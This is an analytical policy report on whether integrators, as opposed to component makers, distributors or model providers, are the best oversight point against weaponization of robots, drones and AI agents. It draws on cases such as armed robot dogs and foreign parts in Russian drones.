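# Systems integrators as a control point for weapons risk in robots, drones and AI agents

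## Parts, integrators and the claim to be tested

A systems integrator is whoever combines ready-made parts into a working system for a particular task. That can be a defence company with thousands of employees, a drone workshop, or one person with a laptop. People increasingly build drones, robots and AI agents (programs in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser) this way, from parts that have both civilian and military uses and that almost anyone can buy or download. This has prompted the claim that the risk of such a system becoming a weapon lies mostly with the integrator, who fits the parts to a mission, and that oversight should therefore target integrators rather than the companies that make the parts.

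The same frame, motors, radio and autopilot software can make a small drone that carries a camera over a wheat field to look for diseased plants, or one that carries an explosive towards a person. The motor is identical in both cases, so its maker cannot tell by inspecting it how the drone will be used. Somebody else chooses the load and the route, during assembly or after it.

Something close to this has happened with software. ArduPilot is a free autopilot program that runs, by its developers' count, in more than a million vehicles. They list crop scouting, livestock monitoring, bridge inspection and cargo delivery among its uses, and describe its aim as "the peaceful benefit of all". 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* describes how Ukraine's security service used it in Operation Spider Web, a drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025.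 Chris Anderson, one of its creators, remarked that he had launched it from his basement 18 years earlier. The project makes no hardware, and anyone may download and change the code, so it is hard to see what the developers could have done about the attack.

### The vocabulary

A component is a part that its maker sells or gives away for many uses. Motors, chips, flight controllers (the small computers that keep drones steady), whole robot bodies and AI models are all components, and one machine can contain many of them. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on large AI models, lists seven kinds of building block besides the model itself. One turns sensor data into observations, one plans, one picks the next action, one converts that action into movements the body can make, and one drives the motors. Middleware passes messages between them, and outside services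 such as cloud computing support the system. A language model often does the planning.

Whether something is a component depends on how it is used. A camera drone is a finished product to the company that built it, but a component to someone who bolts something else onto it. That person is also an integrator, though they may never have thought of themselves as one.

Industrial robotics has long recognised the integrator's role. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, treats a robot on its own as "partly completed machinery" and devotes a separate safety standard, ISO 10218-2, to fitting it into a particular workplace, because many hazards arise from the application. A robot arm that lifts a large box of paper tissues presents a different risk from one that lifts a small, hot metal bolt. In the standard, ISO avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" because engineers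 can only verify an application as collaborative, never a robot by itself. Most of the integrator claim is the same point applied to weapons, that whether a robot is a weapon depends on its application. The analogy is limited because ISO excludes military, law-enforcement and airborne uses from the standard, covers only misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, and assumes that the integrator wants the machine to be safe.

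The payload is whatever a drone or robot carries to do its task, such as a camera, a parcel or a weapon. Weaponization means turning a general-purpose system into one meant to injure, destroy or attack, which often involves changing the payload. An AI agent has no physical payload, so the nearest equivalent is the tools and instructions somebody gives it.

The meaning of "dual-use" has changed. According to Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful purposes. People who work on arms control and export control now apply it to anything with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates, it can also describe a technology with a good or harmless main purpose and a harmful second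 use that its developers never intended. Righetti and Boulanin adopt this last, broad sense, though they note that military use need not be misuse. From here on, this report uses the export-control sense, which suits a comparison of supply chains better because it leaves open whether a given military use is wrong.

Diversion is different from weaponization. GRIP's *Tackling (Arms)Diversion* defines it as military or dual-use goods ending up with unauthorised users, or being used under prohibited conditions. The Flemish Peace Institute (2024) reproduces a longer definition, which adds that diversion can happen at any point in a transfer, including assembly. A contractor that arms a robot for its own country's army under a lawful contract weaponizes it without diverting anything, while a trader who passes restricted chips to a sanctioned factory diverts them without building a weapon. An overseer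 might need to catch either, and the best place to catch one may work poorly for the other.

A control point is a place in a supply chain where an overseer can detect and stop harmful use. The idea has a precedent in legal scholarship. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to go along with a client's fraud. These gatekeepers are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries. An integrator can be a gatekeeper, such as a firm that builds inspection drones and can turn down a customer's strange request. But an integrator who builds a weapon for his own use is the wrongdoer, so someone else has to notice him because he has no client to refuse.

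### From component maker to operator

For a physical system, a component maker typically sells motors or chips to a distributor, which resells them, and the parts may pass through several distributors. An integrator buys and combines the parts, then adds software and a payload. A buyer, such as a farm, a police force or an army, pays for the finished system, and an operator runs it. A hobbyist can be integrator, buyer and operator at once.

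AI agents have a similar chain. A model developer trains the model, and a cloud company, reseller or download site provides access to it. A scaffold builder then writes the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. An organisation deploys the resulting agent, and a user gives it tasks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out much the same list and includes scaffolding among the ways a "downstream developer" modifies someone else's model. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, also records what each party contributes, and the AI entries in the last column below draw on it.

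| Place in the chain | Drone or robot | AI agent | What this party usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Component maker | Model developer | How the part works; for a model, also its training data and the form of its release |
| Resale | Distributor | Cloud company, reseller or download site | Who gets the part |
| Assembly | Integrator | Scaffold builder | Payload and software, or prompts, tools and guardrails |
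| Acquisition | Buyer | Deployer | What the system is for, who may use it, who can override it |
| Use | Operator | User | The single mission or task |

Sources define "deployer" differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a deployer is the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The table uses this definition. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model for a specific use, which this report calls an integrator.

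The two columns do not match perfectly. A supplier can withhold chips from a customer because they are physical, but restricting access to trained models is much harder, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. An agent's parts, unlike a drone's motor, can also change after assembly. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) lists models, prompts, plugins and third-party tool servers among these parts, and warns that agents discover some tools while running, and that the behaviour of those tools was not fixed at deployment. The user of an agent also decides less than the operator of a drone does. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy (deciding what to achieve), which stays with the human, from solution autonomy (working out how to achieve it), which passes to the AI.

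*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps about 9,700 AI organisations using more than 13,000 public documents, and finds that a network describes the supply chain better than a line does. A party is upstream of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work depends on, and downstream if it receives it. One company can be both, such as a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications. A chokepoint exists where a few organisations control a flow that many depend on. The search began from 36 large model developers, and the map is densest around them. The map covers only organisations, so it is unlikely to include a person writing a scaffold alone at home, although that person is also an integrator.

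### Where the claim comes from

The claim is an inference from work by different authors on open robotics, AI governance and the parts inside weapons.

Righetti and Boulanin collect cases of open civilian robotics software being put to military use. The Robot Operating System, a widely used free software toolkit, has a military offshoot. Ukrainian makers of attack drones use Betaflight, a free flight-control program. The Islamic State group has been misusing shop-bought drones and open software for almost a decade. Righetti and Boulanin argue that nuclear and biological weapons need resources that few have, while any motivated individual or group could make improvised mobile weapons from open designs and ordinary commercial parts. In a shorter version for IEEE Spectrum, they infer that misuse of open robotics work is probably more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological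 research.

They also observe that the likelihood of misuse depends on how much work remains to make a weapon. A tested software package is much closer to a weapon than a theoretical paper is. The remaining work is integration, which is why the integrator looks so important. But Righetti and Boulanin expect open AI models for robots to work across more kinds of robot body with less engineering effort. As that happens, the integrator's share of the work shrinks and more people can do it, which is a problem for the claim.

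Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) discuss integrators from the perspective of AI governance in *Position*. They write that most systems built on an AI model add little to what the model can do, but that where integration adds a lot, the system's provider becomes "an important node" for safety and should take at least some of the responsibility. They concede that it is hard to pick out the relevant providers from so many. The third body of work traces parts back from weapons. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written with the investigators of Conflict Armament Research, traces commercially available parts found in missiles and drones. Its findings suggest that controls on parts fail to stop some of them from reaching weapons makers, and that someone should look further along the supply chain.

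None of these authors concludes that oversight should shift from everyone else to integrators. Righetti and Boulanin aim most of their remedies at people who publish: risk assessments before release, screening of papers, and repositories that ask users who they are and what they intend. Goemans and colleagues want to keep the existing controls on models and add to them. Because the claim takes its premises from people who mostly recommend something else, it needs its own argument.

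### The rival answers

One alternative is to put pressure on component makers, because changes they make affect everyone later in the supply chain. A US Senate subcommittee reported in September 2024 that American companies had made most of the foreign components in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, according to Shephard Media's *Russia is evading sanctions and purchasing US components for its arsenal*. If so many parts come from companies under US law, the United States could start by putting pressure on those companies.

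Distributors are another candidate because they see who is ordering, which a chip maker selling in bulk often does not. Hayes calls for distributors to be more accountable and for stronger end-use controls (legal rules that apply because of what a product is for, whether or not it is on a control list).

For AI, many would start with the model provider. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will have to require upstream developers to limit the risks of later modification, because downstream developers are numerous and varied and may know too little about the underlying model to judge the effects of their own changes. Williams and colleagues would regulate downstream developers directly only where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Goemans and colleagues report a related objection to their own position, which is that the impressive systems built around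 models have mostly used models at or near the frontier, so the model may remain the main point of leverage.

Reed and colleagues give reason to think that users know better than integrators what a system is for, which would weaken the best argument for watching integrators. Developers know a model's limits but not its eventual use, which users understand most fully. But it is difficult to say who the user is. UNIDIR's *Preventing Diversion in Conventional Arms Transfers*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes uncertainty that undermines end-user paperwork and limits states' ability to monitor where items finally go. It urges states and industry to agree on what "end use" and "end user" mean.

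### Five tests of a control point

To compare integrators with these rivals takes a yardstick. The one below is home-made and comes from no treaty or statute.

1. **How few actors are there?** An inspectorate can keep an eye on ten companies, but not on ten thousand workshops.
2. **How much do they know of the purpose?** Someone who cannot tell a survey from an attack has nothing to refuse or report.
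3. **Can they stop the use?** Knowledge achieves little unless the party can withhold something the user needs, at the sale or later.
4. **How easily can a customer replace them?** A refusal only delays a customer who can go next door or do the work himself.
5. **Does the law reach them?** Duties bind only people whom a regulator or court can find and penalise.

Parts of this approach have precedents. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues for AI chips as a control point because large-scale use is detectable, suppliers can exclude customers, officials can measure quantities, and a few firms dominate supply. The questions above about numbers and about stopping the use cover concentration and exclusion. The tests omit quantity because a single drone can do serious harm and counting parts reveals little about their purpose. Reed and colleagues propose dividing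 responsibility along the chain according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They never use these criteria to select a single party, though the regulated user remains primarily responsible. The five tests could likewise identify two or three control points that work only in combination.

They also tend to conflict. Parties closer to the user's end of the chain tend to know more about the purpose, but there are also more of them for an overseer to watch. The integrator claim holds only if some party in the middle knows enough about the mission and is still rare enough, and hard enough to replace, for its refusal to matter.

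## What integration adds, shown by armed ground robots

Integration is the work that remains once someone has all the parts. Someone has to connect them and get software to run them as one machine, then choose a payload, load mission data, test the result and train its users. Armed four-legged robots, often called robot dogs, are a good case study because the body and the weapon can come from different companies, and because journalists have reported on them in enough detail to show who did what.

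### From a walking robot to an armed one

The best-documented example is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the Philadelphia company Ghost Robotics. Gavin Kenneally, the company's chief executive, described it to a US House subcommittee in June 2023 as a platform with its own cameras and microphones and capacity for 22 pounds (10 kilograms) of additional payloads (Kenneally, 2023). He said it can connect to off-the-shelf sensors, such as thermal cameras, and to detectors for dangerous substances, but he did not mention weapons.

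Spare capacity and standard connections make a robot body useful as a component. The integrator does not have to redesign the robot for each new job, whether the job is helpful, such as looking for migrants in distress near a border (one of Kenneally's examples), or harmful. The maker therefore does part of the integrator's work in advance, without knowing what the job will be.

Integration also adds control software, which determines what happens to the images from a thermal camera on a robot's back. Kenneally said the robot can either analyse the images itself for anomalies or stream them to a person at a base station. On an armed robot, this choice is much more serious because it affects how much a person sees before deciding whether to fire.

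Mission data are the details of one place and one task, such as a map or a patrol route. In 2020 Jiren Parikh, then chief executive of Ghost Robotics, predicted in Digital Trends' *Meet Ghost Robotics, the Boston Dynamics of combat bots* that users would soon be able to send the robot a map and have it patrol within a set perimeter. *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* (2021) reported that patrol robots could follow a pre-set route, walk around obstacles and alert an operator to a possible intruder. An overseer could probably learn more about a system's purpose from its mission data than from any other part of it. But these data are harder to oversee because they tend to be added last, and the customer may well enter them alone.

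Testing shows whether the parts work together, which is hard to tell from their separate specifications. In July 2023 the US Army was still fitting various sensors to the Vision 60 to see how well it could do reconnaissance, and was exploring a rifle as another payload, an Army manager told the defence publication Janes. Users also need training. Boston Dynamics, which makes a rival robot called Spot, says it continues to educate and support customers after a sale. That contact gives a supplier more chances to notice an odd use, at least with customers who ask for help.

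The arms control paper *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) defines a weapon as an object that inflicts injury or damage, and a weapon platform as a combination of weapons with a vehicle that can reach enemy targets. An armed robot is a weapon platform, so nobody can make one without integration. That is a reason to watch integrators, but it doesn't establish who the integrator is or whether anyone else knows what they are doing.

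### Who knew what

In the 2020 interview, Parikh said "we've not heard once" of a government that wanted the robot for weapons. A year later, one of the company's robots appeared at a big US Army trade show with a rifle on its back. TWZ's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs* reports that Ghost Robotics had teamed up with the gun maker SWORD International. Ghost Robotics told TWZ that it had not supplied the product card describing the weapon's capabilities, and that an operator fully controlled the weapon. But the company plainly knew that its robot was armed. Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* reports that the company's own display at the show listed "lethality" among the robot's uses, alongside perimeter security and bomb disposal.

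A second weapon supplier appeared in May 2024. *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators* (Altman and Parken, 2024) reports that Ghost Robotics made the body and Onyx Industries made the weapon system, which includes cameras, a remotely operated gun and software that detects people, vehicles and drones. The software alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. The customer was MARSOC, the special operations command of the US Marines, which had two of the armed robots. Altman and Parken do not report who attached the weapon system to the body, so the integrator could have been Onyx, the Marines or both.

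Onyx and MARSOC gave conflicting accounts of whether the robots were already in use. Eric Shell, head of business development at Onyx, said they were already doing tunnel work and perimeter security. MARSOC responded that it was evaluating the robot, not fielding it, and that weapons were "just one of many potential payloads". It added that Onyx's comments might reflect the company's own products more than the command's plans. MARSOC is better placed to know, but it also had a reason to play down the story. In a later interview with Janes, on 10 December, Kenneally said the US military still had no formal requirement for four-legged robots, though he expected new Army funding in 2026.

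Ghost Robotics knew its customers were soldiers and its robot could carry a gun. Parikh had earlier told an interviewer that the company sold only to the US and allied governments, but didn't know what military customers did with its robots and wouldn't dictate to them. Onyx knew it was selling a weapon system, but Shell could not say exactly where the robots were working. Only MARSOC knew the missions, and it had the authority to choose them.

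This case fits poorly with the claim that risk concentrates with integrators. That claim rests largely on the idea that a component maker can't tell how customers will use its product, and here the maker could tell quite well. Its knowledge of the missions was limited partly because it chose not to ask more. The maker was also easy to find. Ghost Robotics' *Robots Are Only Useful If They Live Up To Their Potential* reports more than 1,000 robots shipped, over 25 national security customers and over 20 "solution partners", few enough for an inspectorate to track. But there may have been nothing for an inspectorate to stop, since the customer was a branch of the maker's own government. A maker that objects to weapons provides a harder test.

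### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, six robotics organisations published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics, a Chinese maker of cheap four-legged robots. Contreras (2022) reports in *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* that they were responding to online videos of people mounting weapons on commercial robots. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, said he was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals" and wanted policy to prohibit misuse.

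ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* reproduces the full text of the pledge. The signatories promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended applications "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They set up no body to monitor compliance and no penalty for breaking the pledge. They conceded that their commitment alone was "not enough" and asked policymakers to help.

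The exception for governments is vague. The signatories wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations and their agencies use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The most natural reading is that they did not object to armed forces using the equipment those forces already had. On that reading, they would still object to an army putting a gun on a Spot. But a company that wanted a military contract could interpret the exception more broadly. Boston Dynamics says it will work with police and military agencies on jobs such as inspecting suspicious packages, but it prohibits anyone, including those agencies, from weaponizing its robots.

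The word "support" in the pledge is also hard to interpret. A post on a robotics forum, *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, points to a US Army project that fitted a sensor payload to four Spot robots, using software intended as a baseline for robotic combat vehicles. It argues that signatories whose robots or software contribute to such programmes already support weaponization. The argument has some merit, but a sensor is not a weapon, and so broad a reading would put almost anyone who publishes useful robotics software in breach. The pledge would be easier to apply if the signatories had said how direct the support must be.

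A voluntary pledge also does not bind companies that decline to sign. Ghost Robotics was not among the six signatories, and neither was Sankaet Pathak's company, whose humanoid robot Koetsier describes in *Terminator?* as "literally built for war". A military buyer refused by one maker can go to another, so the signatories' refusals do more to keep their own robots unarmed than to prevent other robots from being armed.

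### Do a maker's terms bind a later integrator?

Boston Dynamics has tried harder than most to make its opposition to armed robots enforceable. Its conditions of sale forbid customers to arm its robots, use them to support other weapons, or use them to hurt or frighten people or animals. It also asks prospective customers how they plan to use the robot. Michael Perry, a vice president, told Digital Trends that the company often turned down sales that would break its terms, and had recently refused a lucrative one to a haunted house that wanted a robot to scare visitors.

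In a 2020 interview quoted by FAD Magazine (2020), Perry described the penalties for customers who break the terms after delivery. The company can void the warranty, decline to repair the robot and refuse to renew its licence, which would eventually deactivate it. Not long afterwards, an art group called MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot it had bought. Vice reports that Boston Dynamics responded by pointing out that violating the terms voids the warranty on a $74,500 robot. The licence gives the company some control over a Spot after selling it, so Vice went a little far in concluding that it has none, but losing a warranty is unlikely to deter somebody planning an attack.

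A later integrator is even less exposed to the seller's terms. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) defines the customer as the person or entity named on the sales order, and a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. If that customer sells the robot to a second owner, who has a workshop arm it, neither the second owner nor the workshop has promised Boston Dynamics anything. The company might have a claim against the first customer, but winning would not remove the weapon from the robot.

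Leasing gives the maker more control. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the robot remains the company's "sole and exclusive property", and the customer gets only a right to use it on the company's conditions. An integrator who arms a leased robot is therefore altering the company's property, which the company can usually demand back even from someone who isn't its customer. Withholding the licence could also work against such a person, because it affects the robot whoever has it. Both remedies are slow and depend on the company finding out. It learned of the paintball gun easily because MSCHF had released a teaser video.

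A maker's terms bind the first buyer but mostly do not bind a later integrator. The maker can restrict anyone further down the chain only through ownership or a technical lock. Laws on modified products might impose duties beyond those in the contracts.

Price also affects whether a company can review its customers' plans. A company selling a $75,000 robot can afford to talk to each customer. In 2023 Unitree launched a four-legged robot, the Go2, at $1,600, and its consumer models sell on Amazon. At that price, carefully reviewing each buyer's plans could easily cost more than the profit on the sale, so "when possible" may mean hardly ever. Military Times' *Robotics companies don’t want robots weaponized. Will anyone listen?* (2022) cited those two words as a reason for scepticism within days of the pledge.

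### Unitree after the pledge

Military Times also noted that a July 2022 video showed a Unitree robot, reportedly armed by a Russian hoverbike manufacturer, firing a weapon. Unitree signed the pledge three months later.

*The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) reports that two years after the pledge, Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots carrying rifles in joint exercises by the Chinese and Cambodian armed forces. In July 2025, armed Unitree machines appeared in a training exercise at a vocational college in Chongqing. The following month, Unitree stated that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the militarized modifications. Sun thinks this is more or less true. He argues that the state did not need to order Unitree to do anything, because tax incentives, official designations and sales to universities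 brought its products to the military.

The university sales undermine the pledge most. Nearly 30 Chinese universities bought Unitree products over five years, and at least five of its university customers are on US or Canadian export control lists for military-related activities. In procurement documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, North University of China said its purchase was for "weapon science and technology" applications. Sun does not show that anyone at Unitree read those documents. But a fairly modest check on the buyer would have given the company reason to question the sale, since the university had put its purpose in writing and was once known as the "First School for People's Ordnance".

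The robots' origins don't show who would arm them. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on research funded by the US Army. The article's sources are a former defence official and three researchers from the project. One of the researchers, Kenneally, now runs a competitor, so he is not neutral, but the other sources support the account. The same broad line of American military research has therefore contributed to robots on both sides of a rivalry.

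On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 17 newly listed parent companies and 48 subsidiaries of companies already listed. According to the investigative firm Kharon, the Pentagon had moved to expand the list in February, then withdrew the document without explanation. The Pentagon says the list is needed because China's military obtains technology from companies, universities and research programmes that "appear to be civilian entities", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*.

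The Pentagon's listing of Unitree brings no immediate sanctions, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. The Pentagon is barred from signing or renewing contracts directly with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later. These bans keep Unitree out of American military supply chains, but they don't affect whoever put rifles on the B1s or prevent a workshop elsewhere from buying a robot and mounting a rifle on it.

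In July 2026, the US communications regulator went further and banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots on national security grounds, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). This control also applies to the product. It may be sensible if the concern is a foreign robot inside an American building, but it does not cover a domestic integrator working with a domestic robot.

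Unitree's history partly supports the integrator claim. If the company's account is right, third parties armed its robots, and the company's promise did not stop them. But the armed robots appeared in military exercises with a state's approval. Controls on these integrators would have to come from the government that wanted the robots armed, or from a foreign government with little power over them, so knowing who the integrators are does not help much.

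### Why a shorter list of suspects helps

The case for watching integrators is stronger where the authorities want to stop the weapon. It rests on simple arithmetic about rare events. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 1,000,000 people buy parts suitable for robots or drones, and that 1,000 of them intend to make a weapon. A screening method that flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000 would produce 900 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones. Only about 4% of the alarms would be correct, so investigators would have to look into about 22 innocent people for each person who intends to make a weapon.

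Now suppose that the overseer screens only integrators who fit payload mechanisms, and that there are 4,000 of them, including the same 1,000. The method again flags 900 of the 1,000 but wrongly flags only 60 of the other 3,000, so about 94% of the alarms are right.

The screening method is equally accurate for both groups. An alarm multiplies the odds that a person intends a weapon by 45 (90% divided by 2%), but those odds start at 1 to 999 among part buyers and 1 to 3 among integrators. To get equally reliable alarms from the full million, the overseer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.006%, and it is hard to imagine a questionnaire or purchase record that could do that.

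| Invented example | All part buyers | Integrators, all visible | Integrators, 800 working unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People screened | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| Of whom intend a weapon | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 900 | 180 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 60 | 60 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 4% | 94% | 75% |
| Missed, out of all 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 820 |

The last column is the problem case, in which 800 of the 1,000 work unseen, for instance in home workshops. The overseer can screen only the other 200 and catches 180 of them. Three quarters of the alarms are still right, so the system might look fairly successful to the people running it, even though it misses 82% of those it exists to find.

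The example also assumes that someone has already drawn up the list of 4,000, and most of the improvement comes from having that list. Making it is a separate screening problem. Licensing would reveal the integrators who apply for licences. To find the others, an overseer might need sales records from distributors, since even a person working alone at home usually has to get parts from somewhere. In a realistic scheme, the overseer could use those records to identify probable integrators, then investigate them more closely.

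### Telling civilian from military uses

Using the same screening method for both groups probably overstated how well it would work on part buyers. A 90% detection rate requires some visible difference between customers who want a weapon and those who don't, and a motor order may not show one. Vaynman and Volpe offer a way to think about this problem.

They argue that dual-use technologies differ in two ways. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. The second is how deeply a technology is embedded in both military forces and the civilian economy. They call this "integration", but they don't mean assembling parts, so "embeddedness" is a clearer word here.

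Each dimension creates a different obstacle to arms control. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need extensive access to detect a violation. When a technology is deeply embedded, giving inspectors that access exposes other military secrets and ordinary business. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems the "dead zone", and they expect states to have little success agreeing on limits for technologies in it.

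Most components would be hard to distinguish and deeply embedded, which is how Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors, vacuum pumps and internal combustion engines in a quick coding of examples. Stealth technology is an exception. It is embedded but easy to distinguish, which makes a component like that a better target for controls of its own. Vaynman and Volpe leave components out of their main data because they study efforts to control complete weapons and platforms, "armored vehicles rather than engines". They also warn against reading too much into the absence of treaties on components, since states had little to gain from limiting most of them.

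A robot body, like an engine, doesn't reveal whether it is meant for a weapon, but the same body with a gun on it is fairly easy to recognise as one. The machine becomes recognisable at some point during integration, when the integrator is present. This seems to be the best theoretical argument for treating integrators as a control point.

But on-site access may not be enough for an inspector. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors into German factories to enforce the Treaty of Versailles's limits on arms production. Germany had about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors had instructions to separate general machinery from machinery intended especially for war material, but they struggled because many machines could serve either purpose. One firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Finished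 artillery is easy to distinguish from commercial goods, but the firm could still disguise the work that led up to it.

Treaties between states are also harder than most problems a domestic regulator faces. A government can search a workshop under its own law without revealing its secrets to a rival. So the dead zone is probably less of an obstacle inside one country, though it is still hard to tell one motor order from another.

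### When only the operator knows

An integrator may also sell a general-purpose product. A company could combine a robot body, a thermal camera and software that recognises people, and sell the same machine to a rescue team, a warehouse that wants to detect burglars or an army that may want to find targets. Only the operator knows the purpose, so the integrator has the same problem as the component maker, one step later in the supply chain.

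This objection is right for many products. Onyx offers a version of its system with sensors and no gun. Ghost Robotics' *Optimizing Military Operations* advertises a robot arm for the Vision 60 that can retrieve objects and open doors, and the company told Janes that military customers wanted an arm for bomb disposal and breaching (forced entry). An overseer who monitored the firm that fits the arm would learn little about where or why it will be used.

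The objection is much weaker for a company that fits a weapon. Onyx knows that its gun system is a weapon, though it may not know where soldiers will take the robot or whom they will aim at. An integrator can often tell whether a machine is a weapon without being able to tell whether someone will use it lawfully. An overseer who wants to prevent private individuals from arming robots mostly needs to know whether the machine is a weapon. If the worry is that a lawful buyer will misuse an armed robot or pass it on, the integrator's knowledge isn't enough and the overseer has to watch the buyer.

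The operator does not always know best either. MSCHF chose the payload, place and purpose for its armed Spot robot, then let people control it over the internet from their phones. One of them, a Digital Trends journalist, fired paintballs in a Brooklyn gallery from thousands of miles away.

Swappable payloads make it harder to use integrators as a control point. A soldier or hobbyist who removes the camera from a finished robot and attaches a weapon has completed the last step of integration, and so has become an integrator. If anyone who turns a robot into a weapon counts as an integrator, the claim that integrators are a control point is true by definition. It has practical value only if overseers can identify the relevant integrators before the robot goes into use, which is easier with a company that exhibits its products than with a customer who swaps the payload.

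Software could make this final step smaller still. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers what could happen if capable robots ran on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Its main concern is hijacking, in which an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from making robots do harm with the strength and mobility they already have. Nobody would need to fit a payload in a workshop. This is a scenario, not a record of incidents. In this kind of weaponization, the original integrator would be a victim, and the useful control points would be the robot's maker and whoever controls its updates.

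Vermeer and colleagues propose applying the cybersecurity principle of least functionality to robots. A robot should have only the hardware and software that its task requires, and anyone who wants to add a capability should have to justify it. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can do far less damage than a hacked humanoid. The principle suits platform makers poorly, because spare capacity helps them sell robots. It suits integrators better, because they know the task and can leave out or disable what it doesn't need, whereas a maker selling to everybody has to guess what each buyer will need.

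They would also ban the production and sale of weaponized, generally capable, AGI-enabled robots for all civilian purposes, even if armies may have them. They acknowledge several difficulties. Stakeholders would have to agree that the ban is worth its economic cost. Legitimate companies might design products that comply with the wording of the ban but defeat its purpose, and there could be too many robots for inspectors to audit. Rogue builders could ignore the ban, and they are also the most likely to be missing from any list of integrators.

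## How far controls on parts have worked

An overseer who cannot control an integrator directly may still be able to cut off its supply of parts. For example, foreign governments know where Russia's largest attack-drone factory is, in the Alabuga industrial zone, and what it builds, but they cannot inspect it or withdraw its licence. Short of attacking the factory, they can do little except interfere with its imports. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition that now has 39 members has been trying to cut off supplies to Russia's weapons makers, mainly by restricting exports of electronics.

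### What investigators found in the wreckage

The best evidence on how well controls on parts have worked comes from a 2025 study by Hayes and Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons diverted to war zones. CAR's field teams examine missiles and drones used in Ukraine, photograph the parts and record any markings. They then ask manufacturers, governments and traders to identify who bought each part. Since the invasion, the teams have documented well over 12,000 components from about 300 manufacturers. CAR had sent more than 1,500 trace requests by April 2025.

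This collection is large but not a random sample. CAR sees only some of the wreckage, in varying condition, and cannot identify every part. A part's brand name also doesn't reliably show where it was made, because many chip companies design chips but have factories in other countries make them. Companies have confirmed to CAR that some parts carrying their names are counterfeit.

In a sample of 3,211 components, CAR found a large difference between Russia's missiles and its drones. The last column below is calculated from CAR's percentages, excluding parts of unknown origin.

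| Russian weapons | Foreign | Russian | Unknown | Foreign share where origin is known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ballistic and cruise missiles | 52.5% | 36.2% | 11.2% | 59% |
| Drones | 67.7% | 7.4% | 24.9% | 90% |

The foreign share is even higher in the Shahed 136, an Iranian long-range attack drone that Russia also builds as the Geran-2. CAR examined nearly 2,000 parts from 20 of these drones and could identify the brand on more than 1,400. All but 15 of those came from companies outside Russia and Iran. Even if every unidentified part were Russian or Iranian, about 70% of the total would still be foreign. CAR cites an estimate that Alabuga built at least 4,700 of these drones in the first eight months of 2024, so occasional small-scale smuggling would not have supplied enough chips.

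CAR found no evidence that any of the manufacturers had sold parts for these weapons directly to Russia since the invasion, or had known in advance that their products would end up in them. This fits the case for placing controls on integrators, because a regulator who fined companies whose names appeared on parts in the wreckage would mostly be fining firms that had lost track of those parts at least one sale before they reached Russia.

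### How diversion works

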